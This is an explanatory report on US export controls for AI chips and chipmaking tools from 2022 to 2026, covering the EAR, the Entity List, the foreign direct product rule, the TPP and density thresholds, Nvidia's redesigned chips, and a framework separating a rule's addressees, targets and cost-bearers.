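# Whom AI chip export controls bind: foreign buyers, US sellers and US AI developers

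## What the chip export controls are and how they developed

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign places or people. The requirement depends on the transaction, so a company may sell a processor freely at home but need a license to ship the same processor to Shanghai. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China, along with the machines and software a Chinese factory would need to make such chips.

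The chip export controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. BIS is responsible for most "dual-use" items, which are commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). AI chips are dual-use because the same processor can run a customer-service chatbot or simulate a missile in flight. BIS writes its controls into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the president broad authority over dual-use exports and has no expiry date. BIS has used that authority to impose the chip controls through regulations and letters, without a new act of Congress.

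### When a sale needs a license

A company's obligations depend on five facts, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. For chips, the obligations depend mostly on the first four.

The Commerce Control List classifies items under entries that each have a code and the reasons for control. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. The list can also include intangible items. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the model weights of certain advanced AI systems, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters classify their own items, and a classification mistake does not excuse exporting without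 a required license. Software and technology that are already public are mostly not subject to the EAR.

Whether a shipment needs a license then depends on its destination. For many items, a table called the Country Chart lists countries against reasons for control, and a mark in a cell means the shipment needs a license unless an exception applies. The main chip requirement of October 2022 covered shipments to China, but not a server containing the same chips shipped to Germany.

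License requirements can depend more on the buyer than on the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign persons and organizations whose activities it considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A seller may need a license to ship a listed buyer items that an unlisted buyer in the same city could get without one. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the best-known name on the list. But restrictions tied to a name may not follow a business when it is sold. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed its partnerships with US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). For chips, BIS has since considered a buyer's corporate parentage as well as its name. Its guidance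 on data centers (BIS, 2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses when a customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the customer itself is in another country.

BIS can also require a license for an item it does not otherwise control because of what the buyer intends to do with it. These end-use controls used to concern weapons of mass destruction, but in October 2022 BIS extended them to the production of advanced chips in China, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The remote access rule of November 2026 is also an end-use control. It covers chips for a data center anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the center will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from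 the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A seller can still export a chip that requires a license if the government approves the sale. Commerce handles the application, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each review it and recommend an answer within 30 days. Sellers can estimate their chances from the review policy that BIS publishes. In October 2022, BIS set a "presumption of denial" for most applications to send the listed chips to China, though it later clarified that it could still approve particular cases. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, a powerful chip from the US designer Nvidia, from that presumption to case-by-case review, but sellers still had to apply for a license.

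### Foreign factories, foreign staff and private letters

Many advanced chips are designed by a company in California, made in a factory in Taiwan and never enter the United States. US licensing can still cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS expanded the rule to cover Huawei's suppliers, so a Taiwanese factory that used American equipment to make chips for Huawei came under US export controls, even though both companies were foreign. BIS announced two more rules of this type in December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. They cover foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any amount of US-origin circuitry, a definition that CSIS reads as including practically every chip on earth.

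Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's country. If an American firm shows a controlled design file to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office, it may need the same license as if it had sent the file to China. The bureau's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4 percent of all license applications, and about 44 percent of them concerned Chinese nationals. In October 2022 BIS left deemed exports out of its main license requirement for chips, so chip designers did not need new licenses under that requirement for Chinese staff in the United States.

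BIS can impose a license requirement without publishing a rule, by sending a company an is-informed letter that says it now needs a license for a stated transaction. The public chip controls began this way in late August 2022, when BIS sent notices to Nvidia and AMD some weeks before the general rule, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) records. The government does not publish these letters, and they often precede broader public restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to require the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a license before giving foreign persons access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that step unprecedented.

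### Why chips

Training a leading AI model takes so many calculations that a company needs thousands of specialized chips. Data and methods matter too, but they are harder to stop at a border, since anyone can copy a method once a researcher publishes it. A chip is a physical object that somebody must manufacture, sell and deliver, so a government can intervene at several points.

It also helps that there are few manufacturers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has pointed out that the United States and a small number of democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs. The forum primer *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* finds only a handful of companies at each stage of the supply chain. Nvidia designs the leading chips and TSMC of Taiwan makes them. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, sell the design software, while ASML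 of the Netherlands and Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States sell the factory equipment. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Because of this scarcity, a long-standing objection to export controls was weak for advanced AI chips in 2022. The objection is that if a buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere, the exporting country's firms lose sales and the buyer goes without nothing. The term for this in US regulations is "foreign availability", and an applicant can cite it to contest the denial of a license. The objection would have been stronger if BIS had controlled only the chips, since China could then have bought the tools and made its own, so BIS covered the tools in the same rule.

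The controls had two weaknesses from the start. First, some of the chokepoints are in other countries. Soon after the October 2022 rule, a US official conceded that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Netherlands and Japan announced their own license requirements for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Second, a company can use a chip without possessing it. Chinese firms could rent computing power from data centers abroad, and many US lawmakers complained about this gap, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

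### What the October 2022 rule was for

BIS said at the start of the rule that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and for intelligence work and surveillance. Most of the uses it described were military, including faster battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons systems, electronic warfare, and calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS added that China was using AI surveillance tools on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

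BIS was concerned about the Chinese military but restricted sales to the whole country, citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS argued that under this policy a seller can hardly tell which items will end up in a weapons program, so controls that depend on the seller's knowledge lose much of their effect.

BIS again gave military modernization as the purpose when it revised the rule a year later, in a version that took effect on November 17, 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Officials also spoke of a broader aim. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." If Chinese companies built excellent chatbots but the Chinese army got nothing, the rule would have achieved its military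 purpose but failed by Raimondo's standard. Both aims concern danger from China. The reasons BIS gave in 2022 did not include harm done by an American company's own models.

### From 2022 to the end of 2026

BIS has both tightened and loosened the controls since then. Some of the early tightening responded to Nvidia's redesigned chips. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips. BIS controlled those a year later, and Nvidia then released the H20. In 2025, BIS first required a license for the H20 and then, by August, approved its sale on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, as the Congressional Research Service reports.

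The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and some model weights. On May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Commerce withdrew the order to Anthropic on June 30, 2026, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

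| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 2023 | BIS adds chips designed to fall just below the 2022 limits | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | BIS adds 140 names to the Entity List and widens the foreign direct product rule | Squire Patton Boggs |
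| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which it abandons in May | Morrison Foerster |
| April to August 2025 | BIS demands a license for Nvidia's H20, then approves sales | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | BIS opens the H200 to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| June 2026 | Commerce restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models, then withdraws the order | Mayer Brown; Cybersecurity News |
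| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely | Morrison Foerster |

The export controls are binding federal policy on AI, which is rare in the United States. Seven of the eight entries concern chips, and their duties fall mainly on the companies that sell, make or ship the hardware. The companies whose progress BIS wants to slow are in China, largely beyond the reach of American courts. A US developer could buy the same chips for a data center in Texas, train a model on them and release it in the United States without applying to BIS.

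## What it means for a rule to bind someone

It is natural to say that the chip controls bind Chinese companies, since those companies go without the chips. But a Shanghai company that orders a restricted processor from Nvidia does not usually break US law by asking. Nvidia breaks the law if it ships the processor without a license. "Bind" can describe either company's situation, so it helps to have separate names for the roles people play under a rule:

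- The *addressee* is the person or firm that a rule commands, and that a court or agency can punish for breaking it.
- The *target* is the person, firm or state whose abilities the rule's makers want to limit.
- A *cost-bearer* is anyone who ends up worse off because of the rule, whether or not the rule names them.
- A *beneficiary* is anyone who ends up better off because of the rule, including people its makers never meant to help.

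Under a speed limit, the driver is the addressee, the target and a cost-bearer, and pedestrians are beneficiaries. Export controls split these roles among several companies, often in different countries.

The addressee is usually clear from the text of the rule. Finding the target requires looking at the reasons the rule's makers gave and the facts that trigger it. Who gains or loses depends on how people respond, so the result can surprise the government. Economists make a similar distinction about taxes, since the person legally required to pay may not be the one who ends up worse off (Fullerton and Metcalf 2002). If a landlord passes on a property tax through the rent, the tenant bears the cost even though the landlord owes the tax.

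Other writers use some of these words differently. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, use "target" for the party that has to follow a rule, which this report calls the "addressee". In Hans Kelsen's legal philosophy, which Stevenson discusses, the immediate addressee of a legal norm is the official who applies it.

### Who has to obey the chip controls

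BIS's *Part 736*, which lists the EAR's general prohibitions, says that "you" may not export a controlled item "to another country" without a license or an exception. BIS defines "you" as any person, including foreign citizens, firms and governments. The prohibitions therefore address a company of any nationality that exports a controlled item, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A Shanghai company that only orders chips has done none of these things, and it goes without the chips because nobody may lawfully sell to it.

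Buyers who know about a violation are an exception. Part 736 also forbids anyone to order, buy, store or use an item while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. BIS's *Part 764*, on enforcement, specifies that this prohibition covers "a non-U.S. Third Party". So it applies to a Shanghai company that knowingly buys smuggled chips. Under Part 764, willful violators face fines of up to $1 million and, if they are individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Those penalties may not deter a company with no staff or property within reach of US courts. BIS can also issue a denial order against the company, but the order works by forbidding everyone else to supply it with items under the EAR.

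The law takes this approach in other fields too. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. A chip vendor is in a similar position, except that the accountant's client has broken the law, while a Chinese company that trains a model on American chips may not have.

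### Which way a rule points

A rule points outward if its target is foreign, and inward if its target is the conduct of domestic developers. The nationality of whoever must follow the rule makes no difference. Nvidia is American and the controls have reduced its sales, but they point outward because BIS wrote them to limit what China can do with AI. If Congress required American labs to test new models for help with bioweapons before releasing them, that rule would point inward, because Congress would be trying to change what the labs do.

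This matters partly because the chip controls do not restrict how an American lab uses its processors at home, while a testing requirement would apply to the lab even if it had no foreign customers.

The distinction also matters for the claim that rivalry with China can produce only rules aimed abroad. A senator who wants the United States to stay ahead could support a ban on chip sales to Shanghai and, for the same reason, oppose a testing requirement that might delay American models. Sorting rules by addressee would put both measures in one category, since both are addressed to US companies, and the chip controls alone would then refute the claim.

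In unclear cases, it helps to ask what would satisfy the people who made the rule. If China gave up advanced AI tomorrow, BIS would have little reason to keep its chip restrictions on China, but Congress would still have a reason to require the bioweapons test. Some rules have mixed purposes. A requirement that labs protect their model weights from theft might be aimed at foreign spies, at careless labs or at both. Other rules, such as a limit on exhaust from a data center's diesel generators, are aimed at neither.

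### Whose conduct the rule changes

A rule binds someone more tightly the more their conduct would change if the rule were removed and everything else stayed the same. If a buyer would get 10,000 chips in a year without the rule and gets 4,000 with it, the rule's effect on the buyer is a loss of 6,000 chips. Its effect on the seller could be close to zero if chips are scarce and another customer takes those 6,000 at the same price.

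Political scientists have used a test like this for treaties. Because governments mostly comply with treaties, some scholars had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that most treaties require only modest departures from what governments would have done anyway. They compared judging treaties by compliance alone to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes without asking whether it had chosen easy music. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

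Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at the time of the agreement or by extending the earlier trend, and admit that both estimates are crude. The choice matters a lot for AI chips because demand has grown so fast. A Chinese company that bought as many chips in 2024 as in 2022 might look unaffected when compared with its own earlier purchases, but badly constrained when compared with its American competitors.

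A legal duty may also have no effect on behavior. If Congress required every frontier lab to run four safety tests and every lab already ran ten, the labs would have a new duty but no reason to change what they do. They could even drop six tests without breaking the law. Putnam makes the same point in *Resurrecting Compliance* about states that do more than a treaty requires: their conduct can get worse without becoming a violation. The duty would begin to matter if a lab wanted to run fewer than four tests, so whether a duty has an effect can depend on the period considered.

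A ban that people can evade constrains them only to the extent that evading it is expensive or difficult. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and a Chinese lab has $90 million to spend. Without a ban, it can buy 3,000 chips. If the ban leaves it dependent on smugglers who charge $45,000, it can buy 2,000, a third fewer. If the smugglers charge only $31,000, it can still buy about 2,900. Delays, missing technical support and the risk of seizure constrain the lab further. Better enforcement can make evasion more expensive or difficult without any change in the wording of the ban.

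Lifting one restriction may change little for a buyer who still faces another, as happened with Nvidia's H200 in 2026. BIS opened the chip to case-by-case review in January, and the US government then approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But in July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible. The Chinese government had its own case-by-case import licenses, under which the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

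When both the US and China restrict chip sales, easing one restriction may change little. The US restriction may still have been the main obstacle before Beijing imposed its own, and easing it had some effect. Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, before it stopped shipping them. The Chinese import restriction also binds Chinese buyers in the strict sense, because it applies to them directly.

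### Five invented cases

The following companies and people are imaginary, though the rules in the first four cases resemble real ones.

If a US chip vendor applies for a license to sell 5,000 processors to an AI company in Shanghai and BIS refuses, the vendor cannot legally ship them. How much the refusal hurts the AI company depends on what else it can buy and at what price.

A foreign foundry uses American tools to make chips to other companies' designs. Under a foreign direct product rule, it therefore needs a US license to make advanced chips for a Chinese designer. It has a reason to obey even though it is not American, because a denial order could cut it off from those tools.

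An engineer who is a US citizen living in China services the machines in a Chinese chip factory, and a new rule forbids "US persons" to do that work. For rules of this type, BIS defines US persons as US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States, so the engineer has to quit. If an equally good Dutch engineer can start on Monday, the rule puts the American out of a job but interrupts the factory's work for only a weekend.

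A US cloud firm rents computing power in its Malaysian data center to a Chinese client. As long as renting is legal, a ban on exporting chips to China means the client loses only the advantages of owning chips over renting them. The government could then require the cloud firm to get a license before serving such clients.

The last company is a US lab with no foreign staff. It buys chips from an American vendor, trains a model in Texas and offers it only to Americans. Part 736 allows any transaction without a license unless the regulations restrict it, and no restriction applies here. The export controls therefore impose no duties on the lab, though state law may.

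| Case | Addressee | Target | Cost-bearers | Likely beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor refused a license | Vendor | Shanghai AI company | Vendor, AI company | Chinese chip designers |
| Foreign foundry with US tools | Foundry | Chinese chip designer | Foundry, designer | Foundries in China |
| US engineer in a Chinese factory | Engineer | Chinese factory | Engineer, perhaps the factory | The replacement engineer |
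| US cloud firm with a Chinese client | Cloud firm | Chinese client | Cloud firm, client | Cloud firms that the rule does not cover |
| US lab training in Texas | None | None | None | None |

The four rules that apply to someone are all aimed abroad. Their makers would say the American public also benefits, if the rules make China's military weaker than it would have been. The Texas lab may also gain, because its Chinese competitors have fewer chips and it faces less competition when buying its own.

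### A foreign target and a domestic burden

Suppose the government orders a US developer to stop giving foreigners access to its best model, because it fears that foreign users will use it to attack American computer networks. The developer cannot tell which of its users are foreign, so it can comply only by switching the model off for everyone. Other companies offer equally good models, and all the users, foreign and American, move to those within a day, so the only loss is the developer's revenue.

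The developer is the order's addressee and the only party it burdens, but the target is foreign users, so by definition the order points outward. Yet removing it would change the developer's conduct a great deal and foreigners' abilities hardly at all. For the developer, the order has the same effect as a ban on releasing the model at home. A rule's direction therefore does not indicate how much it burdens domestic companies or whether it succeeds against its target.

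Anthropic responded to the June 2026 order by disabling Mythos and Fable entirely because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. A government that expects this response might want the model switched off for everyone. One way to test this is to ask what the government would do if the developer could check nationality perfectly. If it would let the developer serve Americans again, the order was aimed at foreign users. If it would still want the model offline, the order was meant to control what the developer releases, however it was worded.

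### Are export controls domestic regulation?

Most people and companies subject to the chip controls are American or do business with Americans, so one might say that every export control is really domestic regulation. Some writers come close to this view. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) presents the AI Diffusion Rule as a shift away from the traditional American preference for not regulating technology. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025), Maroussia Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca argue that it is a misconception that the American AI industry is deregulated, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations heavily shaped AI systems.

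Through export controls, the US government does regulate the AI industry. American executives can go to prison for violating these controls, which are domestic in the sense that they apply to people at home. But domestic safety regulation has a narrower meaning. It places binding duties on a country's own AI developers to prevent harm from their models. A license requirement for chip shipments to Shanghai imposes no such duties. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

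The addressee of a rule is a poor guide to whom it binds, as rules for cloud companies show. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, was meant to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers also keep records on domestic customers who use enough computing power to train frontier models, so that the government could find safety risks at home. Both rules would address the same cloud company, which might even keep the same kinds of records, but the first is aimed at foreign customers and the second would be aimed at American labs.

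## The duties on chip vendors, toolmakers and foundries

BIS built the chip controls through three main rules, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The rules apply to American chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, the companies that equip chip factories, and the foreign factories that make the chips, among others. Each rule also required sellers to find out more before they could ship.

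### The chip test of 2022

A vendor has to measure a product against technical limits to know whether it needs a license. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security set two limits, and a chip needed a license for China only if it reached both.

The first limit was on computing power. The vendor multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on). A chip reached the limit if the result was 4,800 or more, which took 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The vendor had to use the highest speed it advertised, but could ignore the faster "sparse" speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros.

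A chip reached the second limit if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of processors that constantly pass results to one another, so slow links waste computing power.

Sellers also needed a license for many weaker chips if they knew the chips would go into a Chinese supercomputer capable of 100 petaflops (100 million billion high-precision calculations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS expected the whole rule to produce 1,700 extra license applications a year, 1,600 of them for the newly listed chips and computers.

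### The replacement in 2023

A vendor can avoid a test with two conditions by redesigning a chip to fail one of them, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. The National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS responded by dropping the condition on links. BIS also added a measure of how much computing power a chip has for its size.

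The new formulas are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In one such operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets conventionally count that as two operations, hence the 2, so for most chips TPP equals the old score. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

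BIS then sorted data center chips into two groups:

- The more powerful group has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Vendors needed a license to send these to China, and BIS presumed denial.
- The less powerful group has a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Vendors could notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether they could ship without a license.

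Density matters because a buyer could otherwise get around the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on 826 square millimeters of silicon, a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 limit. But each would still have needed a license, because its density would still have been about 6.0.

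BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that vendors neither design nor market for data centers. Vendors could use the notification procedure for the fastest gaming processors, which exceed that limit.

### Four Nvidia chips under both tests

Nvidia's data sheets list the speeds needed to compare its best-known chips of the period. The TPP column shows each chip's dense 16-bit speed multiplied by 16.

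| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | License for China under the 2022 test? | License for China under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 was essentially an H100 with slower links. Its computing power was more than three times BIS's limit, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Its connection to the host computer added 128, which kept the total under the limit of 600, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a license. Under the 2023 test, its TPP alone was enough to require a license.

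With the H20, Nvidia instead cut computing power and kept fast links. Its TPP of 2,368 is less than half of 4,800, so the chip would have passed the 2022 test. The 2023 test also considers density, which for the H20 is about 2.9 (2,368 divided by a die area of about 814 square millimeters). This put the H20 just outside even the less powerful group. With 32 more points of TPP, it would have reached 2,400, where a density of 1.6 is enough to put a chip in that group. On a die smaller than 740 square millimeters, its density would have exceeded 3.2, which is enough for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600.

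Neither formula includes memory speed, which matters a great deal when a chip runs a trained model. The H20 moves about 4 terabytes per second to and from its memory, more than the standard H100. Although the H20 was within the published limits, the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a license to ship the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds.

### Who owns the customer?

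Until late 2023, a vendor selling AI chips to a data center outside China mostly had to worry about whether the chips would end up in China. The 2023 rule also required the vendor to get a license to send them anywhere in the world if the customer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS feared that Chinese companies would otherwise set up data centers abroad and train their models there.

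BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of countries in the Middle East, Central Asia and elsewhere from which chips might be diverted to China. It presumed approval for most of these countries unless the customer was Chinese-owned, so the main burden was applying for the license.

Vendors also had smaller duties. They had to print the chip's classification on the commercial invoice so that later sellers would know it, and BIS gave them five new warning signs to look for in a transaction. One company complained that the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of parts and products, each of which needed "marking, analysis, or other handling". Another commenter thought only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but simplified the chip formula and replaced a vague catch-all with a list of nine specific entries.

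### Toolmakers and their engineers

Toolmakers had duties from the start, in 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed particular machines for depositing the thin layers of metal inside a chip. Some of its descriptions were too broad. One commenter pointed out that factories had used tungsten deposition equipment for more than two decades, including for quite old kinds of chip. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) described the tungsten tools more precisely but added other types of equipment. It also extended the license requirement to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts another 24 types of equipment and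 three types of software covered by the December 2024 rule.

A toolmaker may need a license even for an item that is on no list. Under the 2022 rule, anyone supplying a Chinese factory with any item subject to the EAR, down to an ordinary spare part, needed a license if they knew it would help make chips at a plant producing any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors;
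- NAND flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or below.

Chinese factories that made only older chips could keep buying most tools. Sellers had to find out whether a factory made advanced chips, and some companies asked BIS to name the factories that did. BIS named more of them in December 2024, when it added 140 entries to the Entity List.

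From October 12, 2022, BIS also required US persons to get a license before shipping, helping to ship or servicing items for these advanced Chinese plants, even if the items were entirely foreign and outside the EAR. An American engineer could therefore break US law by repairing a Japanese machine in Wuhan without a license. BIS relied on its power under ECRA to control Americans' support for certain activities, including foreign nuclear, missile and military-intelligence programs. It gave notice that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, even if the engineer did not know where the chips would go.

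The ban took effect within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant. BIS expected only five license applications a year under the main part of the ban, which suggests it expected most people to stop rather than apply. In 2023 it exempted clerical and administrative work and revised the rule to make it easier for Americans to work for companies from closely allied countries. A commenter had pointed out that no ally had imposed a similar restriction on its own citizens.

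### Factories and memory makers abroad

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips for other companies to sell. The United States regulates it through the foreign direct product rule. Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024) explains that the rule extends to items from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of certain US technology or software. Nearly every advanced factory uses American tools. Under the 2022 rule, a foundry like TSMC needed a US license to make a chip above the limits if it knew the chip was going to China. BIS applied the rule to a wider range of foreign products for 28 listed Chinese organizations, including the AI company SenseTime and several supercomputing centers.

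Complying is harder for a foundry than for Nvidia, because a foundry makes other companies' designs and may not know what they are for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a model certificate that companies could pass along the supply chain, but said it did not replace a company's own checks. In 2024, analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI processor sold by Huawei, a company TSMC was not allowed to supply. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that gave foundries and chip-packaging firms extra procedures for checking their customers. In effect, a foundry had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging firm showed otherwise or the chip had few enough transistors.

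The December 2024 rule gave similar duties to memory makers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that data can move quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. BIS set a limit based on how much data a stack can move for its size. Akin's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls* reports that BIS noted that "[a]ll HBM stacks currently in production" exceeded this limit. The Korean companies therefore needed US permission to sell HBM made in Korea to China. BIS created an exception for some HBM shipments, but Chinese chip designers could no longer order the stacks freely.

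Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory factories in China, which use American tools. BIS has treated these factories more leniently than Chinese-owned ones. The 2022 rule provided for case-by-case review for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain allied countries, and Samsung and SK Hynix later received open-ended permission to bring in tools. BIS replaced that permission with annual approvals at the end of 2025.

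### The Dutch and Japanese controls

Several essential tools come only from the Netherlands or Japan, and in 2022 many American companies objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had acted without those countries. If Tokyo Electron could sell what Lam Research could not, Lam would lose a customer and the Chinese factory would still get its machine. BIS answered that the danger was too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls.

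In July 2023, Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Exporters needed individual approval to ship to China, though the rule did not name it, and could ship to 42 friendlier destinations under simpler terms. The Dutch rule took effect that September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upward. ASML had never been able to send China its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, because the Dutch government had not granted a license.

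The Dutch rule did not yet cover older immersion machines such as the NXT:1980i, which factories can use to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. The United States brought these machines under its own controls in October 2023. The EAR normally covers a foreign product only if American content exceeds a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent. BIS set that share at zero for these machines, so a single controlled American part was enough. ASML then had to follow both Dutch and US export rules for machines it built in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own licensing to the older machines and took over the licensing decisions from the United States.

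The December 2024 rule encouraged other countries to adopt their own controls. It brought many foreign-made tools under US control but exempted those shipped from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The same tools shipped from a factory in Malaysia or South Korea were not exempt. ASML's duties in the Netherlands therefore come largely from Dutch law, although much of that law is a result of US pressure.

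### What sellers lost

According to Nvidia's annual reports, customers with billing addresses in China and Hong Kong provided $7.1 billion, or 26 percent of its revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, before the controls. They provided $5.8 billion the next year. But in the year that ended in January 2025 they provided $17.1 billion, because Nvidia had found chips it could still sell there. Sales elsewhere grew so much faster that China's share fell to 13 percent. These figures do not measure the revenue Nvidia lost, because nobody knows how many H100s Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

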